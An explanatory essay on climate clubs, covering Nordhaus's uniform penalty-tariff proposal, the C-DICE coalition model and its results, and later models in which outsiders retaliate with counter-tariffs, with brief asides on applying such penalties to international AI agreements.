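# Climate clubs, trade penalties on outsiders, and whether AI agreements could be enforced the same way

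## Free-riding and the idea of penalizing outsiders

A climate club is a group of countries that accept a common climate obligation and penalize, or deny benefits to, countries that do not. The best-known version comes from the economist William Nordhaus. His paper *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed that members keep their carbon price (what an emitter pays per ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax or permits) at or above an agreed minimum. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Related measures include the trade ban in the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer and the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports. Countries that agree on safety rules for artificial intelligence could in principle try something similar by withholding advanced chips, AI models or market access from outsiders.

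Whether such penalties make sense depends on why countries hold back. Nordhaus argues that they free-ride, meaning they benefit from other countries' efforts without sharing the cost.

### Why countries do too little on their own

In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus compares free-riding countries to people who jump the subway turnstile, and to NATO members that rely on the American military while paying little for the common defense. The problem is worst for global public goods, whose benefits spread around the world no matter who paid for them. A country that cuts carbon dioxide, for example, bears the full cost of its cuts but gets only a small share of the benefit. By contrast, when the United States cut sulfur dioxide, Americans both bore the cost and breathed the cleaner air, so one government could weigh the two, and emissions fell by 84 percent between 1970 and 2014.

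In the essay's rough example, the social cost of carbon, meaning the damage in money done by one more ton of emissions, is $40 for the world, of which perhaps $1 falls on Japan. A Japanese government that considered only Japan's interests would spend up to $1 to avoid a ton, even though the world would gain $40.

Nordhaus turns this into a formula. A country's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus its climate damage. In the simplest version countries differ only in size, so a country with a share θ of world output also suffers a share θ of world damage. Write γ for the global social cost of carbon. Each ton avoided then saves the country θγ, while the next ton always costs more to avoid than the last. A self-interested country stops cutting where the two meet, which gives

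*self-interested carbon price = θ × γ*

whereas the efficient price, which counts everybody's damage, is γ itself.

With ten countries of equal size, θ is one tenth. Each country sets its price at 10 percent of the efficient level, so the world average is $4 instead of $40. Real countries differ in size, which raises the average slightly because a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. The average, weighted by output, is γ times the sum of the squared shares (the Herfindahl index). For actual national outputs, the average is about 12 percent of the efficient level. A fuller model by Nordhaus, with 12 regions and many time periods, gives 11 percent.

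Actual carbon prices have been, if anything, lower. In *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (2021), a set of talks by Nordhaus, Goldberg and Barrett, Nordhaus put the average price across countries in 2019 at a little under $2 a ton, with no price on 80 percent of emissions.

The formula does not specify the size of γ, which matters a good deal for large economies. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig 2025) estimates damage from swings in global average temperature, where most earlier work used each country's local temperature. It finds that one ton of carbon dioxide costs the United States $226, against $22 by the conventional method, and costs the European Union $216. Given the cost of abatement, these figures would justify decarbonizing 86 percent of the American economy and 84 percent of the European one without any treaty. The confidence bands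 are wide, and Bilal and Känzig advise some caution. Even if they are right, free-riding remains a problem, because they put the worldwide damage at $1,367 a ton. The United States therefore bears only about a sixth of the damage from its own emissions, and a smaller country bears much less.

Political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) raise a different doubt in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*. They examined quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for free-riding weak relative to the theory's influence. They put more weight on conflicts within countries over who gains and who loses from climate policy. If they are right, a foreign tariff could still help, but presumably only by affecting those conflicts, for instance by giving exporters a reason to lobby against coal producers.

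### Consent, and why voluntary coalitions stay small

A government can force free-riders within its own country to contribute, but no authority can do the same to countries. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it, with a narrow exception for rules that become customary law. Article 52 voids any treaty that a state accepted under an unlawful threat or use of force, so countries that want others to join a treaty are left with persuasion, payment and economic pressure.

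A treaty binds its members only while they remain members. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the emissions of industrialized countries. By 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Canada later withdrew and, as Nordhaus remarked in The New York Review of Books, faced no consequence except the anger of environmentalists. The United States left the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries write their own pledges, on January 27, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A month later it gave notice that it would also leave the underlying UN climate convention. That exit takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the UN depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026).

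If every country kept its voluntary pledges, projected warming by 2100 would be 0.2°C lower. The UN's October 2026 projections put it at 2.6°C with the pledges and 2.8°C on the present path without them, according to *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (Borenstein, 2026), an Associated Press report.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has spent much of his career studying why this keeps happening. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require deep cuts. Any one of these is easy to achieve by giving up another. The UN climate convention had nearly every country as a member and perfect compliance because it did not require anyone to reduce emissions. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous accounting for their carbon sinks, such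 as forests, before they would ratify, so the treaty kept members by requiring less of them.

With no outside enforcer, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members do better by staying in and complying than by walking away. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modeled such agreements in two ways and found in both that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Later work has mostly agreed, finding that voluntary coalitions are either small, or broad and shallow. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox.

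His simple model shows why. In it, some identical countries band together and choose the carbon price that is best for them jointly. With two members, each counts the other's damage as well as its own, so the price is twice what either would choose alone. With *m* members it is *m* times as high. Spending on abatement rises with the square of the cuts, so each member spends *m*² times what it would spend alone. If a country acting alone spends one unit, a member that leaves saves *m*² − 1 units. But it suffers 4(*m* − 1) units of extra climate damage, because it cuts less itself and because the remaining members, now one fewer, lower their price.

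| Members before one leaves | Abatement cost the leaver saves | Extra damage the leaver suffers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 99 | 36 |

A country loses by leaving a coalition of two, breaks even by leaving a coalition of three, and gains by leaving a coalition of four or more. Ten identical countries therefore end up as five pairs, and the average carbon price rises from 10 percent of the efficient level to 20 percent. Worse climate damage (a larger γ) makes every country cut emissions more, but it does not make a larger coalition hold, because it scales up both columns alike.

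Payments between countries might support larger clubs. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also find that a club without transfers has at most three members. If members can pay non-members, their model supports a club of half the world's countries, and if non-members can make payments too, there is an equilibrium in which every country joins. Nordhaus distrusts this approach because money can be divided in endless ways. Suppose three regions gain 300 units from cooperating, split them equally, and decide by majority. Two of them can agree on 110, 110 and 80 instead, but that split, like any other, can be overturned by two regions that would both gain from a different one. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries from the obligation but otherwise leave sharing out of the design, so he turns to penalties.

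### Clubs, and penalties from outside the problem

The word "club" here has a technical meaning. It is a voluntary group whose members gain from sharing the cost of something with the character of a public good. Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful one:

- there is a public-good-type resource to share, whether a military alliance or a golf course;
- the arrangement, dues included, benefits each member;
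- members can exclude or penalize non-members at relatively low cost to themselves;
- membership is stable, in that no one wants to leave.

The world trading system fits the club model reasonably well. Each member keeps its tariffs on other members' goods low and in return faces low tariffs on its own exports.

Unlike a golf club, which can keep non-members off its course, a climate club cannot stop outsiders from benefiting from a stable climate. It therefore needs something else that outsiders value and members can withhold, and Nordhaus proposes low-tariff access to members' markets.

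Penalties can be internal or external to the original problem. With an internal penalty, such as *tit-for-tat*, if one country pollutes more, the others pollute more in return. The coalitions in the table above already have an internal penalty, since the remaining members cut less after a country leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, points out that the coalition thereby punishes itself along with the leaver. Every other country suffers too, including those that did nothing wrong. When many countries are involved, the threat is painful to carry out and hard to believe.

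Kyoto's compliance rule was even weaker. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes in 2008–12 had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. Barrett observes that this relied on the offender to punish itself. The country also had to agree to its cap for the following period, so it could hold out for one generous enough to offset the extra cuts.

An external penalty uses a relationship outside the agreement's subject, such as trade. Nordhaus gives the example of a whaling treaty whose members tax related imports from a country that will not cooperate. The tariff is unrelated to how many whales are left, and it penalizes the country that stayed out. Tariffs are also attractive as penalties because, within limits, they can benefit the country that imposes them, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides.

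Trade agreements show how much it matters whether a penalty can target a single country. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a US presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. The penalty worked even though it was internal, meaning that it punished a trade violation with trade restrictions. Barrett attributes this to trade being bilateral, which let Europe penalize the United States alone. Countries can't target emissions cuts in this way, because they can't withhold them from just one other country.

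### What a border measure is for

Nordhaus wants his tariff to persuade countries to join the club, so ideally no country would ever pay it. It applies to all of an outsider's goods, regardless of their carbon content, at a rate of perhaps 2 percent. His reasoning is that an outsider harms other countries through all of its emissions, not only those from producing its exports. Barrett accepts that a penalty meant to coerce can be blunt, but argues that it has to be severe to work, and that threats tend to become less credible as they become more severe. If outsiders think the underlying agreement is unfair, the penalty may lead to a trade war.

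Most real proposals have had a more defensive purpose. When one country prices carbon and its neighbor does not, steel or cement production may move to the neighbor, along with its emissions. Economists call this carbon leakage. A carbon border charge addresses it by taxing imports in proportion to their embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making them, so that foreign and domestic producers face the same carbon price in the home market. The charge applies only to goods that cross the border. Coal-fired power plants are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so, as Nordhaus notes, a foreign carbon charge on that electricity would have very little effect.

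The two purposes overlap. Clausing et al. (2025) note that a border charge which gives credit for carbon taxes paid abroad encourages foreign governments to regulate. The exporter owes the money either way, so its own government has a reason to collect it. How strong this incentive is in practice is an empirical question. Barrett expected border adjustments to increase participation somewhat but not to solve the free-riding problem. Ferguson, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Carbon Taxes, Carbon Border Adjustments, and the World Trade Organization*, use border adjustments to address leakage, and payments or country-specific tax rates to address free-riding. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's (2025) account, a government chooses border taxes if it thinks global cooperation is improbable, and a club if it thinks reluctant governments will respond to collective penalties that depend on whether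 they cooperate.

A border measure can also aim to deny outsiders the means to do harm. Climate policy offers little scope for this, because a country can burn its own coal without anything from a climate club. Export controls on nuclear material are the standard example, and controls on advanced AI chips may be another. Denial can work even if the target never joins anything, as long as it can't make the goods or buy them elsewhere. But if a government would keep withholding the goods after an outsider accepted the rules, the controls give that outsider no reason to accept them.

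## Nordhaus's climate club: the model and its results

Nordhaus worked out his climate club in detail for his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2015. He calls the minimum carbon price for members the "international target carbon price", and gives $25 per ton of carbon dioxide as an example. He calls the flat tariff on outsiders' goods the "uniform penalty tariff".

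The penalty is all-or-nothing. In a club with a $25 carbon price, a country with a $20 price would pay the same tariff as a country with none. Nordhaus prefers this design because it leaves each government only two options to compare. He offers the scheme as a blueprint and does not expect any real club to match it exactly.

In a later essay, *The Climate Club*, Nordhaus (2020) sorts international agreements by difficulty. Some, such as the 1912 accord on measuring time, are easy because everybody gains by keeping to them. Trade treaties are harder but can rely on reciprocity, and treaties on global public goods are the hardest. The tariff is meant to give a climate treaty some of the leverage that countries have in trade.

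### Why a flat tariff, and why no side payments

Most scholars who had proposed trade penalties for climate policy wanted a carbon border charge. Nordhaus thinks these charges are complicated to design, cover too little and do hardly anything to bring countries in. Besides the example of American electricity, he cites a 2009 study by Warwick McKibbin and Peter Wilcoxen of border charges in the United States and the European Union, which found them complex to run and of little effect on emissions. His own model gave a similar answer. In a lecture covered in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), he said they were "not a big enough stick to induce participation." (IIASA is a research institute in Austria, where he had first presented the club in 2012.)

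One problem with a carbon border charge is that its size depends on the carbon price. Members that want a heavier penalty have to raise their own carbon price, which also makes joining more expensive. With a flat tariff, they can set the penalty separately from the carbon price.

Simplicity is also why the club sets a price instead of national emissions limits. The Kyoto Protocol gave each country its own cap, so negotiators had to settle a separate number for each one. And when a fixed total of permits is divided, one country's gain is another's loss. Such a division has the same weakness as the earlier 300-unit example, in which two regions could always overturn a split. Nordhaus calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome." With a common carbon price, countries negotiate a single number and don't have to divide a fixed total.

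He leaves out side payments for the same reason, but his example assumes majority rule, under which two regions can decide the third's share, so it may prove less than he wants. Dutta and Mateen get larger clubs in a model where countries make payments voluntarily. *Side payments*, which models a club that grows gradually as its first members pay others to join, also finds that payments can work.

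Nordhaus accepts that the flat tariff would appear to conflict with current trade law. Trade treaties generally don't let a country tax imports because of how foreigners produced them, and this tariff would also tax goods whose production released very little carbon. He proposes "climate amendments" to international and domestic trade law that would explicitly allow uniform tariffs on countries outside a climate treaty and prohibit those countries from retaliating. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on an obscure exception in existing law, because that would leave the tariff's legitimacy in doubt. Having to pass amendments would also mark climate change as an especially grave threat and discourage governments from using such tariffs for every worthy cause.

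But a treaty amendment needs consent too, and a country that expects to stay outside the club has little reason to accept a rule that lets others tax its exports and forbids it to retaliate. Nordhaus does not explain how to get such countries to agree.

### How the C-DICE model works

Nordhaus built a model called C-DICE (Coalition-DICE) to find out which countries would join, and at what carbon price and tariff. It is named after DICE, his long-running model of the climate and the economy. C-DICE divides the world into 15 regions: the European Union, eight single countries (the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan, Canada, Brazil and South Africa) and six groupings such as Latin America and tropical Africa. Each region acts as one government and produces one all-purpose good. The model covers a single period centered on 2011 and uses data for output, trade flows and baseline emissions.

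Each region tries to maximize its own welfare, defined as in the simple model but including the effect of tariffs. A region outside the club sets the low carbon price that is best for itself, θγ in the earlier formula, while a member has to meet the club's target.

Nordhaus's central estimate of the global social cost of carbon was $24 a ton, but because estimates in other studies ranged from $10 to $100, he ran the model with values from $12.5 to $100. He divided the damage among regions in proportion to their GDP. In every run he set the club's target price equal to the assumed social cost of carbon, so a run with a "$100 club" also assumes that each ton does $100 of damage.

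In C-DICE, a small tariff makes the country that levies it richer. When a large importer taxes foreign goods, its residents buy fewer of them, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of the business. The importer's government collects the tariff, and foreign sellers in effect pay part of it through their lower prices. Economists call this a terms-of-trade gain. The tariff also hurts residents who would have bought more imports at the old price, but at low rates the gain is larger than this loss. The net gain peaks at what economists call the optimal tariff and shrinks beyond that, so Nordhaus represents it with a quadratic curve, using numbers from a trade model by the economist Ralph Ossa. The country whose goods are taxed always loses.

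Members tax imports from outsiders and do not tax one another. Outsiders never put a penalty on anybody.

Nordhaus counts a club as stable only if no region, or group of regions acting together, can gain by joining or leaving. This test is stricter than the usual one, which considers one country at a time. A club would fail it, for example, if two regions each preferred to stay as long as the other stayed, but both would do better by leaving together.

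With 15 regions that are each in or out, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible clubs. Comparing each with every other would take about a billion comparisons, so Nordhaus used a search that resembles natural selection. It starts from some club and picks a group of regions at random. Members in the group leave the club, and outsiders in the group join it. If all the regions that switched are better off, the new club replaces the old one, even if other regions lose. The search then picks another group. It stops when it starts cycling through the same clubs or when there is no group whose regions would all gain by switching.

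The search usually found a stable club within 100 draws, and Nordhaus ran it for up to 50,000. Because the draws are random, they can't prove that a club is stable. If exactly one group could overturn a club, his formula gives about a 22 percent chance that 50,000 draws would miss it. He also restarted the search from different clubs, which makes a miss less likely.

He ran the model for 44 "regimes", each combining one of four target prices ($12.5, $25, $50 and $100) with a tariff from 0 to 10 percent, in one-point steps. These tariffs are low by historical standards. The average American tariff was close to 20 percent in the early 1930s, as Nordhaus notes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, his plain-language account of the model in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

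### The American decision, worked through

Suppose the target price is $25, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Nordhaus gives these figures, in billions of dollars a year. The last column is the difference joining makes.

| | US joins | US stays out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
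| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| **Total with no tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** | **−8.2** |
| Trade effect of a 4 percent tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
| **Total with a 4 percent tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** | **44.1** |

The first three rows show the free-rider problem. Other countries' cuts prevent most of the damage that the United States avoids, and it gets that benefit whether or not it joins. By joining, it would spend another $11.6 billion to prevent another $3.4 billion of damage to itself, so without a tariff it would lose $8.2 billion a year.

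A 4 percent tariff turns that loss into a gain of $44.1 billion, a change of $52.3 billion. Only $15.6 billion of the change is a penalty in the ordinary sense, the harm that members' tariffs would do to the United States if it stayed outside the club. The other $36.7 billion, more than two-thirds of the incentive to join, is what the United States gains as a member by levying tariffs on the countries still outside.

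Even without the $36.7 billion, the United States in this example would be $7.4 billion better off inside the club, because it would avoid a $15.6 billion penalty at a cost of $8.2 billion. But the margin would be much smaller, and it would disappear if cutting emissions cost twice as much.

The balance between the two incentives also shifts as the club grows. An early member can put tariffs on most of the world, while the last country to join has nobody left to tax and joins only to avoid the penalty. Nordhaus estimates that with a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member and lose $10 billion a year as the only region outside. The net climate cost of joining is $8.2 billion in both cases, because C-DICE assumes that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage however much everyone else emits. Either incentive is therefore enough to outweigh that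 cost, though the second does so by only $1.8 billion.

Nordhaus also compared the penalty with the harm an outsider does. If the United States stays out, it emits about 800 million more tons a year, and each ton does $21 of damage to other countries, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The penalty at the 2 percent rate is $10 billion. Summed over all 15 regions, the harm is $124 billion and the penalties are $102 billion. He finds the match surprising, since the tariff isn't based on the carbon in the goods. The match is partly a coincidence of these particular numbers, because a higher social cost of carbon would raise the harm without changing the penalty.

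### What happened in the 44 regimes

No region joins at a zero tariff, whatever the target price. Even the pairs of countries that cooperated in the earlier model don't form, because C-DICE offers only one treaty, and its price is far above what two countries would choose. With a tariff, the outcome depends mostly on the target price.

| Target price | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result |
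|---|---|---|
| $12.5 | 9% | Every region joins at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | The club gets over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10%, and at most tariffs the club achieves little |

With a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of only 1 percent, six regions stay out. At $50 with a 6 percent tariff, two stay out, and the world gains $228 billion a year from the club. The tariffs waste some income by discouraging trade, but only $0.7 billion in that case. If every region joins, no income is wasted this way, because nobody pays the tariff. Nordhaus had reported a similar pattern in his 2014 lecture. According to IIASA, most regions joined at $25 or $50, and at best about half as many joined at $75 to $100.

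Some regions join the club more often than others. Across the 40 regimes with a tariff, Canada joins in 88 percent, the European Union in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. A region is more likely to join if it trades a lot, suffers heavy climate damage and can cut emissions cheaply. South Africa's economy is very carbon-intensive, so it faces either expensive cuts or expensive tariffs, and it loses from the club in many regimes. India gains in every regime, even though it stays out of nearly half of them, because it benefits so much from other countries' cuts.

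South Africa's position raises a question of fairness, which Nordhaus partly answers. In 69 of the 600 combinations of region and regime, the region is worse off than it would be with no club. In the others, even outsiders tend to gain, because other countries' emissions cuts help them more than a small tariff hurts them. He concludes that every region would prefer a club with modest carbon prices to the present situation. If the social cost of carbon were $25 and each region could choose the target price, South Africa would pick $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. South Africa would still prefer a target of $18 to no agreement.

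That finding is about what countries would prefer in the model. It doesn't show which target they would agree on, and Nordhaus doesn't address how they would bargain over it.

Six of the 44 regimes never reached a stable club. Three combined the $50 target with low tariffs, and three combined the $100 target with high ones. With a $50 target and a 2 percent tariff, for example, the search kept moving among a few small clubs that averaged about three members. Several groups of regions had almost equally good reasons to form a club, and each could offer regions a better deal than the last. None of the six regimes produced a large club, though none collapsed entirely.

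Nordhaus also applied the model to the Kyoto Protocol. He started with the countries that had accepted binding limits, set the tariff to zero, and ran the search. Every simulation ended with no members, and he concluded that the protocol was "doomed from the start." In practice, the protocol's coverage shrank but did not fall to zero. As first designed, it would have covered 63 percent of the world's 1990 emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

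The simulation is less informative than it seems. With no tariff, Nordhaus's random starting clubs all collapsed too, so the result reveals little about Kyoto's particular membership. It mainly confirms that in C-DICE no region will price carbon at its full social cost without an outside incentive. The simulation could have identified regions different enough from the rest to want that price anyway, but there were none.

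### Why high carbon prices break the club

Joining the club requires a much larger increase in a country's carbon price when the social cost of carbon is higher. If the social cost of carbon is $25, a large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a price of $2.50 by itself and would have to raise it to $25 to join. If the social cost of carbon is $100, the same country would have to go from $10 to $100.

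The cost of joining the club rises faster than the carbon price. Doubling the carbon price in C-DICE doubles the cut in emissions, as the table above shows, and the extra tons are more expensive to avoid, so total spending rises about fourfold. The country's own benefit from those cuts also rises about fourfold, but from a much smaller figure, so the net cost of joining still quadruples. The tariff costs an outsider no more than it did before, because that cost depends on trade.

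In the American example, the net cost of joining rises from $8.2 billion at a price of $25 to about $33 billion at $50 and about $131 billion at $100. If the same countries are members, a 4 percent tariff is still worth $52.3 billion to the United States. It would therefore join at $50, but now for the income from taxing outsiders, since the avoided penalty of $15.6 billion covers less than half the cost. At $100 it would stay out and save almost $80 billion a year.

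Other countries make similar calculations, and each departure weakens the penalty for leaving, because outsiders then face the tariff in fewer markets. At medium tariff rates, Nordhaus finds that a $100 target produces a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target, because so few countries remain in the club to meet it.

Members could try a much higher tariff. Nordhaus stopped at 10 percent because he thought higher rates would begin to seriously burden trade and enforcement. In a later model with more detailed energy markets, Bourany (2024) pairs a carbon price of $110 with a 50 percent tariff, a much larger penalty than Nordhaus considered.

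All this matters more if climate damage is worse than Nordhaus assumed. Bilal and Känzig estimate the damage at $1,367 a ton, far higher than any value he tested, although by their figures the largest economies would want high carbon prices even without a club.

The 2015 model also had only one period, whereas an efficient climate policy generally needs a carbon price that rises over time. Nordhaus left open whether a club could survive a rising price. His working paper, *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021), extends the model to many periods and looks for "supportable" policies, which countries would keep to out of self-interest. Tariffs alone still fail to support very deep cuts, because the cuts cost too much. Rapid progress in low-carbon technology also fails by itself, because each country still cuts emissions only as far as its own benefit justifies, even though cuts are cheaper.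 Tariffs and rapid technological progress together can meet the goals that governments have set, because cheaper technology lowers the cost of joining until a moderate tariff is enough to cover it. The published version, *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021), reaches the same conclusion.

In the December 2020 talks he and colleagues gave, Nordhaus suggested a target carbon price of perhaps $50 with a 3 percent tariff. He said that, depending on the tariff, a club could support a price somewhere between $100 and $200, which is well above the 2015 range. But he added that the club by itself would probably not be enough, because developing the technology it needs also has a free-rider problem. Inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent, and when carbon is underpriced the market doesn't reward them for the emissions they prevent. He therefore wants separate incentives for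 research, which a penalty tariff does not provide.

### What the results depend on

Governments in C-DICE join whenever joining raises national income. Nordhaus acknowledges that this leaves out partisanship, ideology, short-sightedness and the occasional government that cares about the rest of the world. The model also has only one all-purpose good per region, so it has no coal companies that would lose from a carbon price or exporters that would lose from a tariff. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right that such conflicts within countries drive climate policy, a national gain of $44.1 billion might not persuade a government to join. The people who would pay the carbon price are often not the ones who would escape the tariff, and they may have more votes in the legislature.

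The model also leaves out the possibility of a catastrophic climate threshold, which Nordhaus says would raise different problems for the design of a club.

The model also relies heavily on the assumption that small tariffs make money for the countries that levy them, so club members would be glad to carry out their threat. Sanctions that raise prices at home, such as European penalties on Russian energy companies, give the countries that impose them a reason to back down. Nordhaus varied the optimal tariff over a sixfold range and found almost no change in the outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a tariff that costs members money would be a more serious problem than one that earns somewhat less than expected. The results were much more sensitive to the cost of cutting emissions, especially at target prices of $50 and $100, as the arithmetic above suggests.

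A penalty that benefits the countries imposing it is also open to abuse. In the same 2020 talks, the trade economist Pinelopi Goldberg worried that it may be hard to keep politics out of a climate tariff, since governments often use tariffs for geopolitical ends. She also pointed out that the tariff would fall heavily on countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, which emit too little to make much difference. She proposed instead an agreement that starts with the five largest emitters and lets others join later, with no penalty for staying out. That would be easier on poor countries, but by Nordhaus's reasoning it would not reduce free-riding.

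Nordhaus shares some of the worry about trade. He presents his results as an extended example and warns that countries should tie climate policy to the trading system only if the benefits are clear and justify the danger. Governments spent decades negotiating tariffs down, and a club would give them a respectable reason to raise some of them again.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that outsiders do not retaliate. In C-DICE, a country that faces new tariffs from most of its trading partners can only join the club or accept the tariffs. Nordhaus justifies this by assuming that his climate amendments are already in force. Without them, retaliation would reduce the American gain of $44.1 billion in two ways. If the United States joined, outsiders could tax its exports. If it stayed out, it could tax members' exports and recover part of what their tariffs cost it. Economists have since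 built models in which outsiders can retaliate.

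## Later models and experiments: carbon-based tariffs and retaliation

In C-DICE, a small tariff makes club members richer, so an outsider could gain in the same way by taxing imports from members in return.

### How a counter-tariff changes the payoffs

Suppose the world has ten identical countries, some in a club and the rest outside it. All the numbers here are invented. When one country puts a tariff on another's goods, it gains $1 billion a year and the other loses $2 billion. The loss is larger than the gain because the tariff discourages some worthwhile trade. Joining the club has a net climate cost of $4 billion.

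A country deciding whether to become the club's third member would gain $7 billion by joining and taxing the seven remaining outsiders. If it stayed out, the two members would tax its goods and it would lose $4 billion. The tariffs therefore make joining worth $11 billion, which easily covers the climate cost. Joining is worth even more, $16 billion, to a country deciding whether to become the eighth member. It would gain only $2 billion from taxing outsiders, but it would lose $14 billion by staying out.

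Now let outsiders tax members' goods at the same rate.

| Trade effects, $ billion a year (invented) | Joins as third member | Stays out | Joins as eighth member | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' tariffs | +7 | −4 | +2 | −14 |
| Outsiders' counter-tariffs | −14 | +2 | −4 | +7 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **−2** | **−2** | **−7** |

Joining now costs the third country $5 billion in trade on top of the $4 billion climate cost, so it stays out. The eighth country still gains $5 billion in trade by joining, but only $1 billion remains after the climate cost. Every country is in a trade war whether or not it joins, and it fares better on the side with more countries.

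### Why small clubs collapse

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, derive this result for any number of identical countries. Let N be the number of countries and k the number of members once the country in question has joined. If each tariff earns β for the country that levies it and costs ζ for the country on the other end, their equations reduce to

*trade gain from joining = (ζ − β) × (2k − N − 1)*

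If ζ is larger than β, the gain is positive only when k is above (N + 1)/2. Tariffs therefore help hold a club together if it includes more than about half the world, and help break up a smaller one.

Real countries differ in size and in whom they trade with, so Hagen and Schneider also ran a detailed model of trade and energy use. They kept Nordhaus's 15 regions, his four values for the social cost of carbon and his tariffs of up to 10 percent. Members of their club choose the carbon price that is best for them jointly, as in Nordhaus's simple model of coalitions, rather than adopting a fixed target price. They checked all 32,767 possible coalitions, allowing one region at a time to join or leave.

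Retaliation by outsiders makes a climate club much harder to build, but makes little difference once every region has joined. When outsiders retaliate, having no club is always a stable outcome. With a social cost of carbon of $25 and a 2 percent tariff, a region that started a club by itself would lose between roughly $10 billion a year (the United States) and $30 billion (China). A club of every region can also be stable. With a social cost of carbon of $50, it holds at tariffs of 6 percent or more and cuts emissions by 18 percent. Without retaliation, a 5 percent tariff is enough to achieve the same cut.

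The threshold in this model is well above half of world GDP, which is a problem for any existing coalition considering tariffs. With a social cost of carbon of $50, countries with 32 percent of world GDP would cooperate without tariffs. If they introduced tariffs and outsiders retaliated, their coalition would dissolve. Tariffs would make the existing coalition grow only if the social cost of carbon were $12.50, or if it were $25 and the tariff were above 7 percent. However, the voluntary coalitions that would be lost reduce emissions by only 1.4 percent at most. Hagen and Schneider also warn that their model may exaggerate how easily countries can pass the cost of a carbon price on to foreign customers, which would make voluntary cooperation look more attractive than it is.

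In a summary of the published version, Hagen and Schneider add that tariffs can work only if both Europe and the United States belong to the club. The threat of tariffs still helps keep members in a club that is already global, according to *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's notice about the pair's 2022 follow-up.

### Carbon border taxes compared with a club

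Outsiders also retaliate in the model in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025), but the results are more encouraging. The model covers 18 industries in 19 countries and regions, using data for 2014 and a social cost of carbon of $156. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour worked out the best border taxes for each country to find the most that trade policy could achieve.

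Global emissions would fall by 41 percent if every country charged the full social cost of carbon, but by 5.4 percent if each charged only for the damage to itself. Adding the best border taxes to these self-interested carbon prices would cut emissions by another 1.3 percent, which is only 3.4 percent of the further reduction that full cooperation would bring.

Border taxes cannot reach most emissions, because industries that trade little, with a trade-to-GDP ratio below 0.15, account for over 80 percent of the emissions from production. Border taxes also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which lowers their world price and leads countries without a carbon price to burn more. Russia's emissions rise by 7.1 percent with border taxes, compared with 3.5 percent when governments rely on domestic carbon prices. A foreign factory that cuts its emissions also pays the same tax as before, because the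 rate depends on the average for its whole industry in that country. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour note that this weakness may not apply to the European Union's charge, which tries to measure the emissions of individual firms.

A club uses the same border taxes as a threat. Members drop all tariffs on one another and tax trade with outsiders at the rates that benefit members most, and outsiders tax trade with members in the same way. The median rate members charge is about 17 percent. A government can escape the penalty by pricing carbon at home, which also covers emissions from power plants and trucks that a border tax can't reach.

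The carbon price that a club can demand depends on which countries found it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest price at which every other country would still join.

| Founders | Highest price all countries accept, per ton | Cut in global emissions | Share of the cut under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

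Larger founders can impose a heavier penalty on the first countries deciding whether to join, and each country that joins makes the penalty heavier for the rest. When the EU and the United States start the club, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade so much with the founders. China joins late, and India and Australia join last. If China is a founder, the club starts with more market power and doesn't need to persuade the world's largest emitter to join.

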